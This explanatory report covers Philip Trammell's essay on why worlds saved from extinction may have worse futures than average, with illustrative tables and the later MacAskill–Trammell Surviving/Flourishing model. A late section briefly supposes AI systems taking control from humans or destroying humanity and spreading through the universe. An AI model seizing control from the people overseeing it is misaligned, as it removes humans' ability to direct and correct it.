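# Which World Gets Saved: Philip Trammell's argument about the value of preventing extinction

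## What Trammell argued in 2018

*Which World Gets Saved* is a short essay on the value of preventing human extinction. Philip Trammell posted it on 9 November 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with limited time and money. Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI, a research group, and at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where he studies economic growth and AI. He has a doctorate from Oxford and has also worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty.

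People who argue for preventing extinction commonly multiply the reduction in the probability of extinction by the value of the future that would follow. Trammell argued that an effort to prevent extinction makes a difference only in worlds that would have ended without it, and that those worlds may have better or worse futures ahead of them than the average world. If so, the multiplication gives the wrong answer, and the error may differ between kinds of catastrophe.

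### Bostrom's maxim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the multiplication in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, therefore saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom's larger estimate, which allows for space settlement and for minds that run on computers, is 10^52 lives.

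"In expectation" refers to expected value, the average of an outcome's possible values, each weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people saves ten lives in expectation.

From these numbers Bostrom drew a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not think the rule always held. In an earlier essay, he had written with less qualification that a utilitarian, who holds that we should bring about as much total wellbeing as possible, could simplify this imperative to the maxim "Minimize existential risk". Trammell quotes and challenges this maxim in his essay.

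Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Trammell's usage, which this report follows from here on, is slightly narrower. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that brings the value of humanity's future to roughly zero. Extinction would qualify, and so would a war that permanently returned humanity to Stone Age conditions.

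Bostrom's calculation treats equal reductions in risk as equally valuable. He assumed that lives usually have significant positive value and that the values of separate lives add up. On those assumptions, reducing the risk by one in a hundred million is worth a hundred million lives, whether the danger is an asteroid or a war. Trammell accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the future has large positive expected value, but he denies that equal reductions in risk are equally valuable regardless of the danger.

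### Two older objections

Trammell begins with two objections that he says were already common. The first is that the future may contain more pain than pleasure, in which case a utilitarian has little reason to want more of it. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz built a rough model in which humans and animals spread through space living much as they do today. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight. After also considering what future people would want and be able to do, they concluded that reducing extinction risk looks good on most views that judge acts by their consequences.

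The second objection is that, even if survival is good, other work may do more good. Better global institutions or faster economic growth, for example, might improve the whole course of the future. Nick Beckstead had already made a similar point in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He argued that Bostrom's reasoning shows that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to protect or enlarge it. When a reader asked how the two objections differed, Trammell gave an example with made-up figures, in which the resources that would cut existential risk by 0.001% might instead make the future 0.002% better if we survive.

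In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued against Bostrom's maxim on other grounds in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They argued that futures do not simply divide into the near-worthless and the near-best, and that we can improve the values and institutions that become permanent.

Trammell's own objection needs neither of these premises. Someone can believe that the future is very good on average, and that nothing else would improve it more efficiently, and still misjudge the value of preventing a particular catastrophe. An effort is decisive if the catastrophe would have happened without it. The value given survival is the expected value of the future, supposing that no existential catastrophe occurs. The value given decisive rescue is the expected value of the future, supposing that a particular effort was decisive in preventing a catastrophe. The usual calculation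 multiplies the reduction in risk by something like the value given survival, but the good an effort does depends on the value given decisive rescue. Trammell claims that the second value can be much lower than the first, or even negative when the first is large and positive, and that it will in any case vary with the catastrophe.

### Peaceful worlds, violent worlds and the fuse

Trammell's example concerns our uncertainty about whether human violence can end. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that violence has declined over history. Trammell writes that the decline may continue until the last bar fight ends and humanity is at peace for good. Or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain, however favourable the surroundings, and keep breaking out in fights, mass torture and world wars. In a later reply, he stated the contrast more exactly. On the peaceful hypothesis, violence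 has no hard lower limit, so progress eventually eliminates it, whereas on the violent hypothesis we can never get below, say, one world war per century.

In what Trammell calls the extreme case, the future has large positive value if the peaceful hypothesis is true and large negative value if the violent one is. We do not know which world we are in, but if human rage ever comes close to ending the world, that world is more likely to be the violent one, whose future we would not want. The chance that rage might end everything is then a consolation. He writes that world war acts as a "fuse", "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn."

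Asteroid strikes, by contrast, don't depend on how angry people are. Trammell writes that asteroids knock out worlds "on average", so deflecting them saves an average sample of worlds, with the usual mix of violent and peaceful ones. Someone who thinks the peaceful hypothesis is more likely could therefore favour asteroid defence and yet, he says, "might oppose" the work of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that tries to reduce nuclear dangers, because such work disproportionately saves violent worlds.

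That remark is conditional, though out of context it sounds like a recommendation to let a nuclear war happen. It requires that the violent hypothesis make the future bad on balance, not just less good. It also requires that nuclear extinction be much more likely in violent worlds than in peaceful ones, and that the Initiative's work mainly reduce the risk of wars that violent psychology would cause. Trammell asserts none of this, and he immediately adds a milder possibility: the future may be worth having on both hypotheses, with one risk deserving more effort than another. When a reader objected that human nature may be far too malleable for the example to work, he granted that this was a good argument against putting much stock in it. He explained that he had used the example only to illustrate the general point, which could equally involve one's beliefs about technological development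 "or many other things."

### The example with numbers

Trammell put no figures on his two hypotheses and wrote no equation, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the peaceful hypothesis has a probability of 70% and makes the future, if it comes, worth +10, while the violent hypothesis has a probability of 30% and makes it worth −10. The average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4, which on its own would suggest that the future is well worth saving.

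Suppose also that the probability of nuclear extinction is 0.1% in the peaceful world and 2% in the violent one, or 0.67% overall. To keep the comparison fair, suppose the probability of extinction by asteroid is 0.67% in both worlds, though this is absurdly high for a real asteroid. Among 100,000 possible worlds, 70,000 would be peaceful and 30,000 violent.

| | Peaceful worlds | Violent worlds | Total | Average value of the future in the worlds at stake |
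|---|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | +4 |
| Worlds an asteroid would end | 469 | 201 | 670 | +4 |
| Worlds nuclear extinction would end | 70 | 600 | 670 | about −7.9 |

Removing the asteroid risk saves 670 worlds, and seven in ten of them are peaceful, the same share as among all worlds. Removing the nuclear risk also saves 670 worlds, but nearly nine in ten of those are violent, so their average value is (70 × 10 − 600 × 10) ÷ 670, or about −7.9. The usual multiplication gives a value of 670 × 4 = +2,680 units in both cases. That is correct for the asteroid risk, but the true value of removing the nuclear risk is −5,300.

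The sign can change even when the future is good on average. The average stays at +4 throughout, and the value given survival is slightly higher, about +4.1 if nuclear war is the only danger, because war is more likely to end violent worlds than peaceful ones. The sign changes only because of the difference between 0.1% and 2%. If the two probabilities were equal, the nuclear row would match the asteroid row and the correction would be zero.

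The negative sign, however, comes from the assumption that the violent future is so terrible. If that future instead has a value of +2, the average over all worlds rises to +7.6, and the worlds that nuclear extinction would end average about +2.8. Preventing nuclear extinction is then good, but each world it saves is worth a little over a third as much as each world saved from the asteroid. This is Trammell's milder possibility, and it is enough to undermine the maxim, because someone who minimised total existential risk would be indifferent between the two efforts when they should prefer preventing extinction by asteroid.

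The table is also based on the assumption that the effort removes the same share of the risk in both kinds of world, which may not be true. For example, a peace treaty that only peaceful people would keep would save peaceful worlds more often than the table shows.

### Canned beans

A month after the post appeared, a reader asked whether Trammell had in mind a civilisation that barely survives a pandemic and then sinks into permanent chaos. Trammell replied on 10 December 2018 with the example of a bunker full of canned beans. The bunker "saves the world" only after bombs have destroyed most of it, and nobody would expect the future that followed to be very good. He accepted this as an extreme case of his point, since the world has low value in the cases where the bunker is decisive in saving it. But he did not think it the most general illustration, because his point also applies to an effort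 that stops the bombs from falling at all.

The bunker case relies on the damage that a catastrophe does to the world it nearly ends. Trammell's more general claim is about evidence. If only your effort prevented nuclear annihilation, then we probably live in a world more prone to it than we had supposed, which is a bad sign for what comes after.

Either claim can hold without the other. If we deflect an asteroid, neither applies, because the world is undamaged and we learn nothing about human character. If the asteroid hits and a few thousand people survive underground, they inherit a ruined planet, but we have no new reason to think them violent. If we stop a nuclear war before the first launch, every city still stands, but we have saved a world in which people would otherwise have fought that war. If people survive a nuclear war in a bunker, both claims apply. The difference matters in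 practice because damage is a reason to prevent catastrophes early instead of merely surviving them, whereas stopping the war a month sooner doesn't change the evidence about human character.

Trammell says in passing that his point stands even if we never find out whether our own effort was decisive, and hardly anyone does. A smoke alarm, for example, makes a difference only in houses that catch fire. Those houses have worse wiring, on average, than the rest of the street, and a buyer can take this into account before any fire when deciding what the alarm is worth. Similarly, someone valuing an effort to prevent nuclear war has to ask what the world would be like if the effort turned out to matter, because in every other case it changes nothing.

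### What he claimed for the idea

Trammell said that his goal was just to raise the consideration, which he called "obvious once stated" and thought neglected. He left further questions open, among them how to estimate these conditional values and whether one's own decision to act should count as evidence about the future, and said that some might be worth the time to answer carefully and some might not. He concluded only that, contrary to Bostrom's maxim, the utilitarian imperative "might not really" reduce to minimising existential risk. He also reported that MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford-trained philosophers who had thought about humanity's long-term future for years, both told him that they had not thought of the idea and that it was a good point.

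## The case that rescued worlds are worse than average

Trammell's post contains no formula, but a general one is easy to write down. Sort the possible worlds into types, and let p(w) be the probability that we live in a world of type w. Let d(w) be the amount by which an effort lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe in such a world, and let v(w) be the expected value of its future if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Since a catastrophe leaves a value of roughly zero, the effort is worth d(w) × v(w) in a world of type w. Averaging over all the types gives its overall value:

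Σ p(w) d(w) v(w) = E[d] E[v] + Cov(d, v)

Here E[d] is the average reduction in risk and E[v] is the average value of the future, so their product is the usual calculation. The last term is the covariance, which measures how far d and v rise and fall together. If the effort removes the most risk where the future is worst, the covariance is negative and the effort is worth less than the usual calculation implies. The covariance is zero if the effort removes the same amount of risk everywhere or if all the futures are equally good. In the nuclear example above, the usual calculation gave +2,680 units and the true value was about −5,300, so the covariance was about −7,980.

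Dividing the formula by E[d] gives the expected value of the world given that the effort is decisive in saving it, E[v] + Cov(d, v) / E[d]. This is an average over possible futures that weights each type of world in proportion to the effort's chance of being decisive there.

The covariance can also be positive. In a comment under *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell discussed moral circle expansion, the attempt to make people care about a wider range of beings. He thought it might reduce extinction risk in the long run, for example through fewer wars, but only if it first made people more compassionate. It therefore "disproportionately saves 'good worlds'". Anyone who claims that rescued worlds are usually worse than average has to argue that dangerous worlds tend to have poor futures and that the effort to prevent extinction works in those worlds.

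### Surviving and Flourishing

In his essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argued that improving the future we get if we survive deserves about as much priority as making sure we survive. One of his reasons, which came from Trammell, was that a world that needs saving is more likely to be "uncoordinated, poorly directed ...". The series ends with a supplement, *The basic case for better futures* by MacAskill and Trammell (2025), which works through this argument with numbers.

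They set the value of total extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, or 100%. By the best feasible future they mean one at the 99.99th percentile of how well we think things could go. Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to all but guarantee a future of near-zero value. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future given survival. Their model is

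EV ≈ S × F

where EV is the expected value of the future. To reach it, they start from the probability of surviving this century times the value of the future if we do, plus the probability of not surviving times the value if we don't. The second product is close to zero by definition. Humanity might also survive this century and die out in a later one, but they treat that outcome as worth almost nothing too, because they think nearly all the value lies in the far future. This leaves one more factor, the probability of surviving the later centuries. They assume that we cannot affect it and that it is the same for every action under comparison, so they drop it.

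If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S to 81% adds 0.1 percentage points only if F is also 10% in the worlds saved by the increase. MacAskill and Trammell think F is generally lower in those worlds.

### Well-run and badly run worlds

They reason that if an effort made the difference, existential risk was probably high, and worlds with high risk are probably "a shambles in other ways, too". Trammell's 2018 example was a violent streak in human psychology. Their version requires only that the failings that make a world dangerous also tend to make its future worse. For example, governments that cannot agree to control a dangerous weapon may also fail to agree on other important matters. And if our effort was decisive, nobody else would have dealt with the danger in time, whereas in a competent society somebody usually would.

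MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the claim with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 possible worlds.

| | Well-run | Badly run | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flourishing | 19% | 1% | 10% on average |
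| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% on average |
| Worlds that a catastrophe would end | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our effort. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that we are in the badly run state:

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

This matches the table, where 190 of the 200 threatened worlds are badly run. The expected value of F is now 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, down from 10%. Raising S by one percentage point is therefore worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. Half of that remaining value comes from the 5% of threatened worlds that are well run.

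F is measured throughout as a share of the best feasible future, as we estimated it before learning about the rescue. The rescue might also lower that estimate, and F could then rise as a share of the new estimate even though the future itself looked worse.

These illustrative numbers make the badly run state nineteen times as dangerous as the well-run one and its future only a nineteenth as good. The discount shrinks quickly when the contrast is milder. If F were 12% in the well-run state and 8% in the badly run one, with the same risks as before, a decisive rescue would lower overall F only from 10% to 8.2%. If F stayed at 19% and 1% but the risks were 15% and 25%, overall F would fall to about 7.8%. MacAskill and Trammell give no data on how closely danger and poor prospects go together, so their argument supports the direction of the correction better than its size.

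### Two changes to the example

MacAskill and Trammell do not make the next two calculations. The first slightly strengthens their case. They define F as the value of the future given survival, but their starting figure of 10% weights the two states equally even though well-run worlds survive more often. Of the 1,000 worlds in the table, 490 well-run worlds and 310 badly run ones would survive without help. The average F among those 800 is (490 × 19% + 310 × 1%) / 800, or about 12%. From there, the fall to 1.9% is about 6.3-fold instead of about fivefold.

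The second concerns how the effort changes the risk. MacAskill and Trammell set the chance of a decisive rescue in each state equal to the risk there, which assumes that the effort cuts the risk by the same proportion in both states. That need not be true. Each effort in the next table lowers the overall risk from 20% to 19%, but the value given decisive rescue varies tenfold.

| Effect of the effort | Cut in the well-run state | Cut in the badly run state | Value given decisive rescue |
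|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportional cut in both states | 0.1 points | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
| Same absolute cut in both states | 1 point | 1 point | 10% |
| Cut only in the well-run state | 2 points | None | 19% |

A last line of defence that stops one catastrophe in twenty, whatever the state of the world, would belong in the first row. Asteroid defence is closer to the second, since asteroids are equally likely to strike well-run and badly run worlds. A warning system that only competent governments would act on belongs in the third, and it is worth nearly twice what the usual calculation suggests. Someone can therefore agree with MacAskill and Trammell that dangerous worlds tend to be badly run and still deny that a particular effort should be valued less, because that depends on whether the effort would work in those worlds.

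### Danger that outlasts the rescue

The S × F model leaves out how long the rescued future will last. In their notes, MacAskill and Trammell say that including it would strengthen their argument. We don't know how high the risk of catastrophe is in a typical year, and most preventable catastrophes happen in worlds where that risk is high. If we have just prevented one, we probably live in such a world, and another catastrophe may cut the future short.

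A reader of Trammell's original post gave an example. If a programme against bioterrorism prevents extinction, then some people are willing and able to cause harm on that scale. The reader suggested that in such a world it might be better to work on defences against anyone with that aim, whatever technology they use, than against today's biological techniques.

MacAskill and Trammell refer to a related argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022). In his simplest model, adapted from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

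Suppose an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The probability of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus that of all the centuries we can expect to follow. Multiplying the two gives fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk does as much good as halving a 2% risk, because the more dangerous world has a less valuable expected future. An equal absolute cut is worth less when risk is high. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

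Thorstad takes the level of risk as given, whereas MacAskill and Trammell ask what we can infer about it from a rescue. A calculation that is not in either paper combines the two ideas. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and each century is worth v in either case. Surviving this century is worth 100v in the safer world and 5v in the more dangerous one, or 52.5v on average. But if an effort that cuts risk by the same proportion in both worlds turns out to be decisive, the probability that we are in the more dangerous world is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. The expected value of surviving is then only about 9.5v, less than a fifth of the original average, even though each century is equally good in both worlds.

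The argument depends on the danger lasting. Many people who think existential risk is high now also think it will fall sharply if we get through the next few centuries, a view Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. In a later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, he considers an effort that removes a tenth of this century's 20% risk. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the effort is worth 16 centuries of human existence at its present value. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the effort is worth a tenth of one century.

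Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. The technologies that create the danger will keep improving, and he thinks the arguments that greater wisdom or wealth will control the danger are too weak. He does not address the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period. For someone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis, a narrow escape this century is weaker evidence of danger in later centuries, so most of this extra discount disappears.

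### When a rescue might do harm

In another note, MacAskill and Trammell explain why the value given decisive rescue might be negative, as in the nuclear example. High-risk worlds may also be those where people or other agents are most likely to threaten one another with terrible harm, or otherwise cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

In their two-state example, a small change can cancel or reverse the value of a rescue. If the badly run future is worth −1% instead of +1%, the average over both states is still +9%, but a decisive rescue is worth exactly nothing. If it is worth −2%, the average is +8.5% and a decisive rescue is worth about −1%. In the main text, they assume that F is positive "so that it is valuable to raise rather than lower S". By their own reasoning in the note, that is not enough, because the value of the future has to be positive in the worlds the effort would save.

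They say only that a negative value could become plausible on some moral views, and much depends on how heavily suffering is weighted relative to happiness. In draft work, MacAskill tentatively weights bads such as suffering about four to ten times as heavily as goods such as happiness. He also expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods.

### Why the discount favours work on Flourishing

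MacAskill and Trammell think the discount applies only to raising S. If we succeed in raising S, we should expect F to be lower than we thought, but they see no strong reason to expect a lower S if we succeed in raising F.

Even without the discount, they see more room for improvement in F. With S at 80% and F at 10%, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while raising F to 100% would add 72%, or 36 times as much. In the two-state example, eliminating the risk would add only 0.38% (0.2 × 1.9%), while raising F to 100% in both states would add about 70%, or about 185 times as much.

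Work on Flourishing also pays off only in worlds that survive, so the asymmetry is not complete. If such work succeeds mostly in worlds that are likely to end anyway, it too is worth less than it seems. In the two-state example, this effect is modest at most, because S differs between the states by a factor of only about 1.6, while F differs nineteenfold. Improving the future only in the badly run state, where the chance of survival is 62%, is worth 22.5% less than it would be at the average survival rate of 80%, and improving it only in the well-run state, where the chance is 98%, is worth 22.5% more.

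This limit depends on survival being fairly likely. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the opposite case, in which the worlds that survive are mostly strange ones. For example, terrorists may have destroyed the data centres where companies were developing AI, or civilisation may have collapsed. Such worlds are hard to plan for, and the upheaval that saved them may also have undone earlier work to improve the future. The same change may even help or harm depending on why we survived. Shifting power from AI companies to governments might improve the future if we survived because governments were unexpectedly sensible, but worsen it if we survived because they blundered into a nuclear war that halted AI development. Work on Flourishing therefore also requires us to ask which worlds it would affect, although none of this shows that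 raising F is evidence of a lower S.

MacAskill and Trammell conclude that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as Surviving, but they don't claim that it should come first. Before applying any discount for rescued worlds, they estimate that the problem of poor futures is roughly 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving. They also guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, and they say the last estimate is the least certain.

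They also accept that a successful rescue could sometimes be good news about F. In their example, a single fact about computing makes the future both more dangerous and potentially more valuable. They are unsure how strong the links in this example are, so they think their own argument is stronger on balance, but they acknowledge that "this is debatable".

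## The case that the correction is small or reversed

Most objections to the discount for rescued worlds deny either that dangerous worlds have worse futures than safe ones or that efforts to prevent extinction succeed mostly in dangerous worlds. Several come from the comments under *Which World Gets Saved*, where Trammell replied to them.

### Whether dangerous worlds have worse futures

One commenter guessed that "we don't have to think much about which world we're saving", because the long-run value of the future depends mostly on very general facts. In the commenter's view, agents more often seek things that make them happier, pain is probably no easier to create than pleasure, and societies will probably use recreation and rewards more than torture and retribution. If these claims hold equally for violent and peaceful worlds, the correction is close to zero and Bostrom's maxim still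 works as a simplification. The commenter admitted that the claims still needed an argument.

Trammell thought it "totally plausible" that a full analysis would vindicate the maxim. Until someone had done that analysis, he preferred the rule "properly analyze the considerations", except for people who are already very confident or think doom is very near. A commenter then proposed that some do the philosophy while most people work to prevent catastrophes that would interrupt it, and Trammell agreed.

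Brauner and Grosse-Holz had made a fuller argument of this kind. They argue that future agents could want almost anything, so their preferences are much more likely to match ours, or to be unrelated to ours, than to be the exact opposite. Some agents will therefore use their resources to create what we value, and very few will deliberately create what we most want to avoid. Indifferent agents could still do terrible harm as a side effect, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the value in good futures to outweigh the disvalue in bad ones. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the most extreme outcomes, where agents who optimise for good things are more likely than agents who optimise for bad ones.

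This is a better reason to think that a rescue is worth something than to think that it is worth as much as usual. If violent futures in the nuclear example above are worth 0 instead of −10, the average world is worth +7, but the worlds that nuclear extinction would end are still worth only about +1. And if most of the expected value lies in a few extremely good futures, the size of the discount depends on whether a world that nearly destroyed itself is less likely to reach one of them, which general facts about what agents want don't settle.

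### Whether people could change in time

Another commenter objected that the nuclear example assumes a fixed human nature. We may learn little about people in general from one person who was about to start a nuclear war, since people differ and their behaviour depends on their situation. Even if violent tendencies are widespread now, they may not last. The commenter thought social scientists could find very successful ways to reduce violence fairly soon, and that changes to human biology might achieve far more over the following centuries.

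The commenter compared humanity to a child whom we might trust with scissors but not with an assault rifle. Giving Trammell's argument too much weight would be like letting the child keep the rifle on the grounds that an accident would only show that the child would always have been reckless. The comparison is persuasive because many reckless children grow up to be careful adults. Locking up guns mostly protects the more reckless children, but their futures are worth nearly as much as anyone else's.

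Trammell conceded this only for the nuclear example. The commenter replied that even when the danger comes from technology, its link to poor prospects usually depends on psychology. The laws of physics may limit what technology can do, but people decide whether to use it well, and they can change their institutions.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which the commenter MichaelA mentioned elsewhere in the discussion, suggests an exception. On this hypothesis, at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has much stronger policing and global governance. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, for example, a few violent people would be enough to keep the world in danger, however gentle everyone else became.

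A malleable world also has to change fast enough. The next table returns to the nuclear example and adds a chance that people in a violent world reform, after which their future is as good as that of a peaceful world.

| Chance that a violent world reforms | Average value of all worlds | Average value of the worlds nuclear extinction would end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4 | −7.9 |
| 50% | +7 | +1.0 |
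| 75% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| 90% | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Preventing nuclear extinction does more good than harm once the chance of reform passes about 44%, but the discount stays large until reform is very likely. Reform has to come before violent institutions become permanent or another catastrophe strikes. If each century brings a 10% chance of reform and a 10% chance that violent institutions become permanent, reform comes first only about half the time. A rescued world is then worth about a seventh as much as an average one, even though its people would certainly have reformed given enough time. A society that has come close to destroying itself also probably hasn't been quick to adopt whatever methods of reform it already has.

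### Whether the effort mostly saves bad worlds

A third commenter questioned Trammell's claim that the Nuclear Threat Initiative disproportionately saves violent worlds, because much of the risk seems to come from accidents, which don't prove that people are violent. Trammell replied that the claim holds as long as any of the Initiative's effort goes towards preventing intentional catastrophes, and that this could in principle be decisive. But he called it a good point and accepted that the Initiative's work may not differ much from deflecting asteroids.

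Accidents would have to make up a fairly large share of nuclear risk to change the verdict. Suppose accidents are equally likely in peaceful and violent worlds, and the Initiative reduces accidental and intentional risk by the same proportion. If accidents make up half of the nuclear risk in Trammell's example, the worlds at stake are worth about −2 on average. This average reaches zero when accidents make up about two-thirds of the risk. At 90% it is +2.8, still less than the +4 for asteroids.

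However, accidents may not be equally likely in both kinds of world, because a false alarm is more likely to start a war between governments that already expect an attack. Accidents also do less to weaken MacAskill and Trammell's later version of the argument, which concerns badly run worlds rather than violent ones. A government that loses control of its weapons by mistake may be just as careless with other things that affect the long-run future.

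The same problem arises if most danger comes from bad incentives. One commenter, drawing on Pinker, said that very few people want to cause as much harm as possible, and suggested worrying more about companies and governments that cause harm while pursuing profit or national advantage. We would then learn little about human cruelty from a narrow escape. But people can do enormous harm without being cruel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point to factory farming, which exists because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer.

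Efforts to prevent extinction by making people more cooperative or compassionate, such as moral circle expansion, should mostly save good worlds. Suppose a programme permanently turns 300 of the 30,000 violent worlds in the nuclear example into peaceful ones. Their risk of nuclear extinction falls from 2% to 0.1%, which saves about six worlds, each now worth +10. The other 294 would have escaped nuclear extinction anyway, and nearly all of them still do, but their futures are now worth +10 instead of −10. This improvement accounts for about 99% of the programme's benefit, and preventing extinction accounts for the rest.

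The result also depends on the change lasting. If the programme calms people for only a generation, it may prevent a war without making later centuries more peaceful. In his post, Trammell left open how far success in making people more cooperative should count as evidence that the saved world would have a great future.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to prevent extinction often also promote coordination, peace and stability. For example, monitoring for dangerous pathogens can make countries feel less threatened by bioterrorism. They expect these side benefits to be largest for broad efforts aimed directly at peace and cooperation, and smaller and less certain for targeted efforts, which are more neglected.

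Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that efforts to prevent extinction can do good by preventing smaller catastrophes, even when they don't decide whether humanity survives. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and such a disaster could destabilise politics and reverse social progress. They roughly estimate that preventing these smaller catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. The discount for rescued worlds doesn't directly apply to this benefit, because it comes from improving a future that would have happened anyway, and a bad future may have at least as much room for improvement as a good one.

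### When danger and promise go together

The correction reverses if the most dangerous worlds also have the most valuable futures. In MacAskill and Trammell's computing example, we don't know how much an AI system could achieve with a given amount of computation if its algorithms were as good as possible. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may become dangerously capable very quickly, making AI systems more likely to take control from humans. But a civilisation with such algorithms could also create more value with each unit of computing power. So if we prevent an AI takeover that would otherwise have happened, we are more likely to be in a world where very efficient algorithms are possible, and the future may be more valuable than we thought.

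MacAskill and Trammell give no numbers for this example, so the ones in the table are made up. The table has 1,000 possible worlds, half with high potential efficiency and half with low.

| | High efficiency | Low efficiency | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Value of the future | 3 | 1 | 2 on average |
| Risk of AI takeover | 30% | 10% | 20% on average |
| Worlds that survive without help | 350 | 450 | 800 |
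| Worlds that a takeover would end | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The average surviving world has a value of (350 × 3 + 450 × 1) / 800, or 1.875. If the effort cuts the risk by the same proportion in both kinds of world, the average world it rescues has a value of (150 × 3 + 50 × 1) / 200, or 2.5, which is a third more.

MacAskill and Trammell still favour the pessimistic correlation because either link in the example could be weak. Faster progress need not be much more dangerous if people can control the systems it produces. Algorithms that let AI do more useful work per unit of computation may not produce more happiness, or anything else of moral value, per unit.

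Both correlations could hold at once. If they are independent, and each multiplies both the risk and the value of the future, their effects on the value of a rescued world multiply too. Efficiency raises that value by a quarter in the table, from a simple average of 2 to 2.5. In the milder version of the well-run and badly run example, where Flourishing is 12% or 8%, the pessimistic correlation lowers it by 18%. Together they make a rescued world worth 2.5% more than average. With MacAskill and Trammell's original figures of 19% and 1%, a rescued world is worth only about 24% of the average. The sign of the correction therefore depends on the strength of each correlation.

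### What would follow our extinction

All these calculations assign extinction a value of roughly zero, but another civilisation might take our place. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other life on Earth would develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. They also think there is a roughly even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

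Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that we would prefer humanity's future to these alternatives, because our values probably depend partly on human culture and biology. Someone who thinks humanity's future would be bad should therefore expect a replacement's future to be worse, and has less reason to welcome extinction. For instance, if a violent human future is worth −10, and extinction has a 50% chance of leading to another civilisation with an equally bad future, then preventing extinction does half as much harm as it would if nothing replaced humanity. Likewise, saving a good human future achieves less if a replacement's future would also be good.

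The effect varies with the catastrophe. A commenter called TianyiQ noted in 2021 that a pandemic might leave room for another intelligent species to evolve, while AI systems that destroyed humanity might then spread through the universe. Preventing an AI catastrophe may be worthwhile even in a world with a poor human future, because it also prevents whatever the AI would have done.

### Whether a bad future could be stopped later

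A common reply to doubts about the value of the future is that extinction is permanent, whereas a surviving civilisation can still change course. If our descendants find that spreading through space would do more harm than good, they can decide against it, or even end civilisation if necessary. Survival therefore has option value, the value of leaving a choice open until we know more. If option value were large enough, saving even an unpromising world would be good in expectation.

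Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option for future agents to turn down space settlement has fairly little value. To turn it down for moral reasons, agents would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough selflessness and coordination to resist the economic incentives. Agents who met all these conditions would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. The worst futures are more likely to be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't turn settlement down for moral reasons.

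One illustration uses invented values for space settlement. Half of the uncertainty is about who controls the future, and half is about ethics. A disvalue-focused view holds that preventing bad things matters much more than creating good ones, while a balanced view also gives weight to creating them.

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | +100 |

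If the disvalue-focused view is correct, good agents will discover this and refrain from settling space, which changes the −10 to 0, but nobody prevents the outcome worth −100. If all four cases are equally likely, the option to refrain raises the average only from −3.75 to −1.25.

The option is worth even less if a rescue is evidence that indifferent agents will be in control, which is also when Trammell's argument is strongest. If the rescue raises the probability of their control from 50% to 90%, the value of the option falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and the average future is worth about −42.

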